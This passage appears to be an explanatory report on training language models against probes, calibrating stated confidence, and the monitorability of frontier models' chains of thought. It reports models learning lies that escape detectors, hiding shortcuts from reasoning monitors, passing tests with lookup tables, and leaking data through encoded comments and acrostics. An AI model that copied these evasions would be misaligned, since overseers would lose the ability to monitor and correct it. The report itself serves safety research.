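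The models became less harmful, but not always in a way a developer would want. They openly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. One model answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Much of the other output was disrupted text, especially from the Mistral model. The probe penalized signs of harmfulness without specifying a good answer.

Results for honesty were better. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B against dishonesty probes and tested whether it would contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with several, and its answers stayed coherent.

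New probes could still detect both properties after this training. Their AUROC was 0.85–0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98–0.99 for dishonesty, close to the values for the original models. This is evidence against Nanda's worry, at least for models of this size and this amount of training. However, these tests used labeled examples from the same source as the probes' training data. The model might represent harmfulness less clearly when it produces harmful text than when it processes someone else's.

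### A lie detector that helps label data

Developers might also use a probe only to help people label training data. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) simulated this with 65,000 conversations, each of which had a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one, a chief financial officer asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened lately. The assistant's records show that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The truthful reply reports this, and the deceptive one denies that anything happened.

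The simulated labelers preferred a deceptive reply unless the detector flagged it. A lie that escaped the detector was worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a fraction t of lies, an average lie earns

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t.

This is less than 1 whenever t is above one-third. The detector can therefore miss more than half of all lies and still leave a model that doesn't adapt to it better off telling the truth. But a model that can find the kinds of lies the detector misses can earn 2 points each time.

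Cundy and Gleave trained Llama-3.1-8B on these preferences with DPO and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several replies to each prompt and reinforces the better ones. For GRPO, a separate reward model learned from the labels and scored the replies. Three of the trained models, each tested on 100 prompts, gave these results:

| Algorithm | Lies caught by the detector used in labeling | Lies told by the trained model |
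|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rose abruptly when the detector caught less than about 70–75% of lies. The models then deceived users more than 85% of the time, and their lies almost always escaped the detector. DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO lets the model try several replies and learn which ones score well, whereas DPO gives it one fixed pair of replies per prompt.

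The strength of regularization, a penalty for departing from a reference model, also mattered. When the detector caught around 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies about 90% of the time. When the detector caught around 90% of lies, the penalty's strength made much less difference.

Raising the detection rate from 68% to 91% increased false alarms from 0.1% to 1% of truthful replies. A developer who sets a high threshold to save reviewers' time could therefore end up training a deceptive model. In the GRPO run with the weaker detector, many lies still scored higher than typical truthful replies. A lower threshold could have caught these lies afterward, but with more false alarms.

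### Rewards from a frozen model

Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a study of hallucinations, used probes directly as a reward. It first trained probes to find factual claims in a model's text and estimate whether each was false. When a claim looked false, the policy, Gemma-3-12B, could maintain, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning used those scores as the reward.

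The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the policy's text. The policy could therefore raise its reward only by changing what it wrote, not by changing its own activations. The reward also included scores for legibility and relevance, to discourage strange text that happened to score well on the probes.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but only 10 of those points came from the policy hallucinating less on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote, which made its later claims more accurate, and the remaining 13 came from the corrections themselves. The reward probes worked as well on the trained policy's activations as on the frozen model's, so there was no sign that training had made them less reliable.

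Models can learn to evade a probe even when it reads activations from a frozen model. Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model's activations, but their GRPO models still learned to write lies that it missed. Prasad and colleagues think their method worked because correcting mistakes was easier to learn than fooling the probe, and they accept that further training could change this.

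The result also depends on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which labeled the probes' training data and graded the final model with much the same procedure. If Gemini labels a type of false claim as true, the probe can learn the same mistake and the evaluation can miss it, much as with the human simulator in the earlier thought experiment. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to reduce this risk. Using Gemini with web search for the rewards would have cost an estimated $344,000 for the first 300 steps, while the probes cost about $3,800, so developers have a strong incentive to accept some loss of accuracy.

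### Translating activations into text

A probe detects only what its labels define. Some newer tools describe activations in words, so an auditor can notice something nobody thought to train a probe for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a written description. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original activation.

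This training doesn't explicitly reward true or readable descriptions. Suppose the coding agent is about to submit a lookup table, and the verbalizer writes "planning a careful search for primes." If the reconstructor has learned to turn that phrase into the right activation, the pair gets a high reward for a false description. Because the verbalizer is a language model, it can also produce fluent details that fit the context but aren't in the activation.

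Even so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training for all three Claude models they tested. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods, which matters because any one description could be plausible but wrong.

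Simpler tools produce individual words instead of sentences. The Jacobian lens uses averaged derivatives to convert the activations at an intermediate layer into words for the concepts the model represents there. These words can be readable but wrong. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the lens that discards groups of activations that give poor readings and filters out spurious words. They report that it more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

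Anthropic now uses tools that translate activations into text as a basis for monitors on its production systems. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, that the company's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely toward safety work with nearer-term uses. One reason is concern that models will write down less of their reasoning, leaving less for monitors of outputs and chains of thought to catch. The team doesn't yet consider the new tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

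## Confidence estimates compared: stated numbers, token readouts and probes

Researchers can check confidence more directly than explanations or written reasoning, because each answer is either right or wrong. They can test stated numbers, token readouts and probes on the same questions and score all three by the same rule.

### Scoring a confidence report

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 0.9 confidence and gets 45 right, then gives 40 at 0.6 and gets 24 right. The gap is 0.15 in the first bin and zero in the second. The first bin holds 60% of the answers, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

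Researchers also average the Brier score, the squared penalty introduced earlier, over all the answers. Here a right answer at 0.9 confidence scores 0.01, a wrong one scores 0.81, and the average is 0.222.

ECE and the Brier score can both make a model that always reports the same number look better than it is. If this model stated its overall accuracy, 0.69, as its confidence in every answer, its ECE would fall to zero and its Brier score would improve slightly, to 0.214, but its AUROC would drop from 0.58 to 0.5.

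The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating the true probability gives the best expected score. The absolute gap between the stated probability and the outcome is not proper, because it rewards exaggeration. If the true chance is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average gap of 0.42, while stating 1.0 gives only 0.30.

### Why a correctness reward leaves confidence unsupervised

Ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable tasks gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The model gets the same reward for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer, and no more for admitting ignorance than for making a mistake. A confidence number written after the answer doesn't change the reward, so c, the penalty for a false report in the earlier payoff example, is zero. Mehul Damani, who helped develop one of the remedies below, says in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to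 say “I’m not sure”* that standard training "gives the model no incentive to express uncertainty".

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B's confidence on competition problems as they trained it on math with GRPO. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a version of ECE that counts only overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362. This is drift because the model became more accurate while its confidence became a worse guide to its errors.

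In an extreme case from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), a model trained only for correctness got 63.0% of in-domain questions right, with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. It would have got the same scores by stating a confidence of 1.0 after every answer.

### RLCR: one reward for both goals

Damani and colleagues' remedy, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts a Brier penalty from the correctness reward:

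reward = a − (q − a)²,

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward works out to p² − (q − p)². With p = 0.7, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, while stating 1.0 earns 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.40.

With a Brier penalty, a model that gives an answer it knows is wrong and states zero confidence avoids the penalty but earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right, reported with confidence p, earns p² on average, which is higher for any positive p. Among honest reports, the answer most likely to be right also earns the most. Damani and colleagues prove that this holds for the Brier score and other suitably bounded proper scoring rules. It fails for the logarithmic score. At p = 0.5, an honest report has an expected log loss of 0.69, so the total is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is less than the 0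 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the needed paragraphs so that the model would often lack evidence. They also tested bolt-on estimates of the correctness-trained model's confidence. The last two columns average six other datasets:

| Confidence estimate | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
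|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, untrained model | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Stated, correctness reward only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe on the last layer | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Stated, RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR was only slightly less accurate (62.1% against 63.0%), and its stated confidence was better calibrated than either bolt-on estimate. The classifier was a second model of the same size, so capacity alone doesn't explain the advantage. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR may generalize better because the model reasons about its uncertainty in writing, because its confidence had to keep adapting as its accuracy improved, or because solving and rating share the same internal representations. The experiment doesn't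 distinguish between these explanations.

The answer's token probabilities were the best at ranking in-domain answers, but they were far too high. The model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so when it writes the answer, the tokens have probabilities near 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound.

### DCPO: separate credit for the number

A reward that combines correctness and calibration can penalize correct reasoning when the stated confidence is poorly calibrated. Suppose four attempts at a problem are all correct, three with a stated confidence of 0.9 and one with 0.2. Under RLCR, the first three each receive a reward of 0.99 and the last receives 0.36. GRPO compares each reward with the group average, here 0.83, so it makes the last attempt's correct reasoning less likely.

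Ma and colleagues claim a deeper conflict between training for accuracy and training for calibration. They prove that the two gradients point in opposing directions when a model is overconfident and its right answers tend to come with higher confidence than its wrong ones. In that case, an update toward accuracy raises average confidence, while calibration requires lowering it. Damani and colleagues' theorem is compatible with this, because it describes the best possible policy, while the conflict arises in individual updates during training.

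A weakness of the proof is that it treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed. Suppose a model is right half the time and states 0.95 confidence when right and 0.85 when wrong. An update that raises its accuracy to 60% also raises its average confidence from 0.90 to 0.91, but its overconfidence shrinks from 0.40 to 0.31. The credit problem in the four-attempt example doesn't depend on this assumption and is probably the better argument for separating the rewards.

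Ma and colleagues' method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), rewards the reasoning tokens for correctness and the confidence tokens for calibration, and masks the gradients so that neither reward affects the other's tokens. The target for the stated number combines the attempt's outcome with the success rate of its group of attempts, which is less noisy. If six of eight attempts succeed, the group rate is 0.75, while each individual outcome is 0 or 1. In their tests on five math benchmarks, DCPO matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO and cut Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 before training to 0.128.

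A later comparison was less favorable to DCPO. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same collection of math problems but tested it on somewhat different benchmarks. DCPO was again more accurate than RLCR (72.2% versus 68.2%), but its ECE was 0.217, slightly worse than the 0.199 from training with a correctness reward alone.

One possible reason is that DCPO scores the stated number by its absolute gap from the target. With p = 0.7 and equal weight on the two parts of the mixture, the target is 0.85 after a right answer and 0.35 after a wrong one. A model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones scores best by always stating 0.85, whereas under a squared gap it would score best by stating 0.70.

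### CREDO: a readout instead of a sampled number

Fan and colleagues think the reward is the wrong thing to fix. They describe every confidence report as a confidence channel, defined by how the model emits the number and the training path through which the calibration objective reaches it. RLCR and DCPO use different rewards but the same channel, because in both the model samples a numeral as text and training scores the result.

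Sampling adds noise to stated confidence. If a model states 0.6 half the time and 0.8 the other half in the same situation, its average is 0.7, but its expected squared error is higher by the variance, 0.01, than if it always stated 0.7. The model can avoid this added error by always giving the same number in the same situation. In practice, models also reuse a few numbers across different questions, which this consistency doesn't require. In every text-based method that Fan and colleagues tested, the reports were spread over the equivalent of fewer than ten equally common values. On coding tasks, DCPO gave its highest value to half of all answers. A program deciding which answers to trust can't rank those that share a number.

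Their method, CREDO (for "confidence readout"), reserves two tokens, H and L, and computes confidence from their relative probability at a fixed place after the answer:

c = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L)) = σ(z_H − z_L).

Here z_H and z_L are the logits of the two tokens, and σ is the logistic function, applied to their difference. If H has probability 0.06 and L has 0.02, the confidence is 0.75. The confidence c is computed without sampling and can take any value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the squared gap between c and a DCPO-style mixed target, with gradients passing directly through c. The answer and a short written analysis of confidence each get a separate reward.

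Passing gradients through a toxicity probe, as described earlier, can lower the probe's reading without changing the model's behavior. CREDO is less exposed to this problem because its loss is lower when the confidence reading, c, matches whether the answer is right, so moving c without regard to correctness raises the loss.

CREDO also uses the readout to train the answers. Attempts where confidence and outcome disagree strongly, such as a success at c = 0.1, count for more in the update, so the report helps shape the behavior. Removing this weighting lowered math accuracy from 75.3% to 72.1%.

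The math results for Qwen3-8B were as follows. CREDO's first three figures come from one training run, while the others average three.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on the most confident half | Usable thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9% | 0.472 | 0.644 | 71.2% | 34 |
| Correctness only | 70.6% | 0.199 | 0.775 | 92.7% | 21 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 0.831 | 95.2% | 15 |
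| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.217 | 0.848 | 95.8% | 22 |
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 | 98.6% | 372 |

The last two columns concern abstention. If the model answers only the half of the questions where it is most confident, it gets 1.4% of them wrong with CREDO and 4.2% with DCPO. On code, CREDO's advantage was smaller and not statistically significant, with 88.5% of the most confident half correct compared with 86.3% for DCPO.

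Fan and colleagues also tested changing only how the confidence number was read out. For each text-based method, they replaced the sampled number with an average over all possible digits, weighted by the model's probability for each. For the correctness-trained model, this improved the ranking of answers by confidence, raising AUROC on math from 0.775 to 0.864 without retraining, so sampling had lost information. ECE barely moved, from 0.199 to 0.192, so calibrating the values still takes training.

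### Whether text can be repaired

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, agree that stated numbers cluster but attribute this to the values models already use before reinforcement learning. In three models, fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 0.5 before that training. A model can learn only from values it outputs, and they show that the training gradient for any value is proportional to how often the model already uses it. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC didn't rise, because the model shifted its stated confidence among a few values it already used often without learning to separate right answers from wrong ones.

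Their solution is to start with a round of supervised fine-tuning on examples spread evenly over the range of confidence values. This improved both calibration and ranking for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, at similar accuracy. Confidence stated in sampled text may therefore be easier to fix than Fan and colleagues suggest, though it remains coarser than a token readout.

### Probes on forecasts

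Damani and colleagues' linear probe did poorly on new datasets, but it read only the last layer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) searched all 36 layers of Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict news events, and tried several ways of combining activations across the text. Probes in the middle to late layers worked best. Some types of probe ranked forecasts well but were overconfident, so calibration depended on the choice of probe.

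The best probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, against 0.093 for the probability the model stated. Forecasts to which the model gave a probability of 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those it gave 0.75 came true only 44% of the time. On this model, the two estimates ranked forecasts about equally well by how likely they were to come true, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe was better calibrated because it had learned from labeled outcomes how to scale its probabilities.

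Using labeled outcomes to correct the stated number might give the same benefit. Sarfati and colleagues tried this in a separate math test, on a model trained with their reproduction of DCPO. The corrected number had a slightly lower ECE than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143, but the probe was better at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative. On two GLM models that hadn't been trained for forecasting, the uncorrected stated numbers were much worse than the probe. For GLM-4.5-Air, the stated probability had an ECE of 0.255 and an AUROC of 0.691, compared with 0.102 and 0.783 for the probe.

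The same study checked the forecaster's written reasoning by removing one news article at a time from the prompt and looking for changes in the stated probability, the reasoning and the probe's output. In 460 cases, the removal moved the forecast by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs on the same prompt. The probe's output still moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of those 107 cases.

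Across all the tests, changes in the probe correlated with changes in the forecast at 0.57, while in the removal test, changes in the reasoning correlated with changes in the forecast at only 0.22. The measure of reasoning was crude because it counted overlapping words and characters, so it could miss a small but important edit. The model disclosed its use of planted evidence more often. When the researchers inserted a fabricated article, the model used the false evidence and cited it on 81.2% of questions, and used it without citing it on 2.5%.

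Another test suggests that the reasoning can miss so much because most forecasts don't depend on it. When a larger version of the forecaster had to answer without reasoning, it gave its usual answer on 67% of questions, and its stated confidence hardly changed.

A probe can also correct the built-in report. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, had Qwen3-4B solve math problems and then answer "yes" or "no" when asked if it was confident. It answered "yes" 97.5% of the time. When a frozen probe detected signs that a confident answer was wrong, the method adjusted the strength of certain attention heads just before the model wrote "yes" or "no". This changed 82.2% of the yeses for wrong answers to no, but also 10.8% of the yeses for correct ones. The adjustment comes after the model has solved the problem, so it can't change the solution.

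### A signal that is already there

If a probe can read accurate confidence estimates from a model whose stated confidence is inaccurate, training may only need to connect the model's statements to that internal signal. Guo, Gu and colleagues found evidence for this in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (April 2026). Training with their reward, which is algebraically the same as RLCR's, lowered ECE on factual questions from 0.383 to 0.049 while accuracy stayed about the same. The share of errors with stated confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

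Guo and colleagues then examined the model's internal state at the point where it writes the number. Before training, the model gave high digits to both right and wrong answers. Afterward, it gave low digits to doubtful answers, though the overall structure of its representations had changed little. They conclude that training sharpened a signal the model already had. Teaching the model to write a special "uncertain" marker in the middle of its reasoning changed the later layers much more, so some built-in reports may require larger changes to the policy than others.

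In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found that linear probes could predict both accuracy and stated confidence in three small open models, but from nearly perpendicular directions in each model's activations. When a model solved a problem and rated itself in the same response, related directions for accuracy and stated confidence became opposed. Miao and Ungar improved calibration four- to sevenfold by reading the accuracy signal first, then steering the stated number to match it in a separate step. RLCR gets good calibration from a single response, so training seems able to overcome the opposition.

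A model's activations are sometimes a weak signal of whether its answer is right. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B's activations just before the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, about the same as with the answer's token probabilities.

### Whether models act on their confidence

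A model that reports 60% confidence ought to decline a bet that pays off only above 90%. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this by telling models that a right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0 and a wrong answer cost λ points. With confidence c, answering earns c − (1 − c)λ on average, so it pays to answer only if

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

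The confidence threshold for answering rather than abstaining is 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100. On HLE, a set of very hard questions, the models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties. GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 0.67, yet when the penalty was 10 or more, its choice to answer or abstain matched its stated confidence only 25.6% of the time. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figure was 40.3%. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

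When the researchers themselves applied the threshold rule to each model's stated confidence, every model's score improved. GPT-5-mini's rose from −0.537 to −0.087 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. This is weaker evidence for the value of the stated numbers than it appears, because a model that abstained on every question would have scored zero, higher than any of them.

Kumaran and colleagues found a much closer connection. They asked GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions, then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained 56.6% of the time, mostly on questions where its token probabilities had shown low confidence. In Gemma 3 27B, they changed the internal confidence signal directly. Raising it from low to high cut abstention from 66.5% to 7.0%, so confidence helped cause the decision.

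The wording of the tests probably explains much of the disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry, whereas Wang, Zhou and colleagues left the model to work out what a numerical penalty implied. Models seem to use confidence to decide which questions to skip but are bad at setting the threshold. Even when told to answer if it was more than 46% confident, GPT-4o abstained half the time at 80% confidence.

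Stated confidence may predict whether a model will give its answer to a user better than whether that answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and state their confidence, then later choose whether to give that answer to a user or reply "I don't know." In nearly every combination of four models and two datasets, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by up to 0.26 in AUROC. Token probabilities did not consistently predict one better than the other.

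This pattern could arise if the stated number were a noisy estimate of correctness and the model applied a cutoff to it. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would answer or abstain, but it predicted correctness barely better than chance. A stated number can therefore report fairly faithfully what the model is about to do while being a poor estimate of whether the model is right. RLCR, DCPO and CREDO all train the number toward correctness, and none of their rewards requires the model's decision to follow it.

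### What a calibrated number leaves out

Calibration holds on average over a set of questions. If a model's stated confidence is always 0.7, and it answers 90% of history questions and 50% of chemistry questions correctly, it is perfectly calibrated on an equal mix of the two. But it is underconfident in history and overconfident in chemistry, so a user who asks only about chemistry would trust it too much.

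Every design is less well calibrated on new kinds of question. RLCR's ECE rose from 0.03 on its training task to 0.21 on other datasets. When Wang, Luo and colleagues moved an RLCR-trained model from one math benchmark to a much harder one, its success rate dropped by 39.1% but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%. On forecasting questions from a different news source, the ECE of Sarfati and colleagues' probe rose from 0.044 to 0.140, though the stated probability had a higher ECE still, at 0.178.

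Calibration also depends on what counts as correct. If developers train the coding agent's confidence against the visible tests, a lookup table passes every time, so the agent is perfectly calibrated when it submits one and states 1.0. Training against hidden tests would lower that number to something like 0.05. But an honest attempt at a very hard problem could also warrant 0.05, and a reviewer couldn't tell from the number which of the two the agent had submitted.

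## What developers and government testers have observed in frontier models

Experiments on small models can isolate a cause, but their tasks and shortcuts are artificial. Developers can observe the models people actually use. Because they change the data, the rewards and sometimes the architecture from one model to the next, a decline in monitorability usually has several possible causes. The most informative observations come from the few cases where a developer also had a comparison run.

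### A penalty that reached the reasoning

In October 2026, Google disclosed that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning too in one small training run. The run wasn't part of any production model, but Google used it to estimate what happens when training puts pressure on a chain of thought (CoT). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common during training, while terms related to shortcuts became 61% less common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

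The 61% refers to words, so it overstates how many disclosures disappeared. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and disclosed 89 of them. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, to 126, the model would disclose about 80 at the end. Disclosed shortcuts would have fallen by only a tenth, while undisclosed ones would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to about 46. The model probably also wrote less about the shortcuts it still disclosed.

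In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, since ordinary training didn't produce it. But the evidence comes from only two runs, and in the small-model experiments, identical setups sometimes led to different results. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention could also still have risen in the comparison run if the model took more shortcuts as training went on.

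### Graders that could read the reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally exposed models' chain of thought (CoT) to the process that sets rewards in training. OpenAI built a system to scan past training runs for rewards on the CoT. It found that some graders, which are language models that score transcripts to help set the reward, had access to the CoT of released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic's error exposed the CoT in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

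OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability. Access to the CoT had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the error hadn't affected the score, but it didn't do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have caused.

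The error could still have suppressed rare but important disclosures. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's transcripts. If the model mentioned power-seeking goals in one of every 1,000 of those, and the grader penalized it only when it did so, the penalty would apply to about 15 transcripts in every million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) Frontier training runs are so large that even this might teach a model to stop mentioning such goals. The monitorability score wouldn't change if the rest of the reasoning stayed as open as before. Redwood Research put the chance that the error had suppressed concerning statements like these at perhaps 3%.

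OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the CoT. Nearly all of them had more affected samples than any of the released models. The properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, didn't change substantially. Rare admissions of bad intentions might be more sensitive to this pressure, and Redwood Research suggested testing properties closer to such admissions.

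These findings are compatible with Google's. Google's model initially mentioned almost nine in ten of its shortcuts, so the penalty had plenty of text to act on. OpenAI's graders gave much the same scores with or without access to the reasoning, so training put little pressure on the reasoning to change.

### When a model needs to write less

Even if training does not reward or penalize the CoT, it can become less informative because the model no longer needs it to do the task. In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of how this might happen at different stages of a model's development. The study measured two proxies for monitorability: no-CoT capability (what a model can do without written reasoning) and controllability (its ability to follow instructions about the CoT).

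Capability without a chain of thought (CoT) improved with some architectural changes and with lower perplexity in the base model. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. Reinforcement learning and training on data written by other models could increase controllability. OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their CoTs.

OpenAI acknowledges that both proxies are imperfect. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out the steps, and a model that can disguise its reasoning on request may never do so unprompted. The study is therefore better evidence of what future models will be able to leave out of their written reasoning than of what they will leave out.

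Architecture has this effect because a Transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers between one written token and the next, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence. If a calculation needs 300 such steps and the network can do 60 per token, it has to write at least four intermediate results, which a monitor may be able to read. If the network runs its layers twice before each token, it can do 120 steps and needs to write only two intermediate results. If it runs them five times, it doesn't need to write any.

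Better pretraining can have the same effect without extra layers. If the model learns a method that needs only 50 steps, it can finish the calculation before writing anything. When a calculation fits between two tokens, a false report about it needn't interfere with it, so *c*, the amount a false report subtracts in the payoff example, can be zero. As models do more between tokens, they can misreport more kinds of misbehavior without disrupting the misbehavior.

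### GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model in September, reports a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought (CoT) monitorability compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. Averaged across the tests, Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths when the monitor read only the CoT or the full transcript, but higher when the monitor read only the actions.

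Most of the gap in CoT monitorability arose because Astra wrote shorter CoTs, and more often wrote little or nothing. A change in length alone can cause a large drop in monitorability. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of misbehavior from long CoTs and 40% from short ones, whichever model wrote them. If the older model writes long CoTs 80% of the time and the newer one 40% of the time, the monitor catches 80% of the older model's misbehavior but only 60% of the newer one's.

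When OpenAI compared longer CoTs of equal length, the gap largely closed on several tests, including one with coding tasks that the model couldn't complete honestly. But each length corresponds to a reasoning setting, so this comparison often pairs Astra at a higher setting with Sol at a lower one. At the same medium setting, Astra's CoTs were much shorter and its scores were lower on almost every test.

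Some differences remained when the CoTs were of equal length. When OpenAI added a patient's opinion to the prompt in one health test, Astra's answers shifted, but the rationale in its CoT looked independent of the opinion. In short CoTs on the impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code modularization, while Sol more openly described it as bypassing a constraint. OpenAI considers Astra's wording more ambiguous, but not necessarily deliberate concealment.

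The improvement in monitoring from actions alone is partly real, since Astra's final answers more often cited the information that had influenced them. But in another test, both models secretly leaked confidential figures, and Astra scored better only because it hid them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and image captions.

Controllability also rose sharply. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on Astra, and the system card includes the results:

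| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions about its CoT, for CoTs of 750–1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Follows a constraint on its CoT (UK AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon on math problems without a CoT (UK AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The last row shows how long a problem would take a person if the model solves problems of that difficulty half the time. UK AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. A separate analysis, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, gives a range of 8 minutes to an hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely. The range is wide because the available benchmark has too few long problems for a model this capable. Even the bottom of the range is more than twice UK AISI's figure for Sol.

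In one of OpenAI's examples, models are asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. Sol's CoT still names William Clark, who served under Ronald Reagan. Astra's CoT describes sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and Astra then answers correctly. Recalling a name takes little computation, so the CoT doesn't have to be about the question.

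The evidence is more reassuring for tasks that require written reasoning. Astra sometimes evaded monitors when OpenAI instructed it to, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide the reasoning a task required inside unrelated text. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to misbehavior that needs no CoT. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, objects that written notes can help with a bad plan without revealing it. For example, a revolutionary could still write down train times in a notebook that the secret police read. The need for written reasoning would therefore limit evasion only when a monitor would recognize that reasoning as suspicious.

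UK AISI also found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than Sol's. People could generally follow it, but it contained more unclear phrases, and preliminary evidence suggested that it became harder to read late in long tasks. Outside testers were also missing up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that OpenAI's interface normally supplies in some long simulated cyber tasks, a problem that didn't come from the model's training. UK AISI didn't test whether Astra evades monitors in practice and made no claim about its overall monitorability.

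### Awareness of being tested

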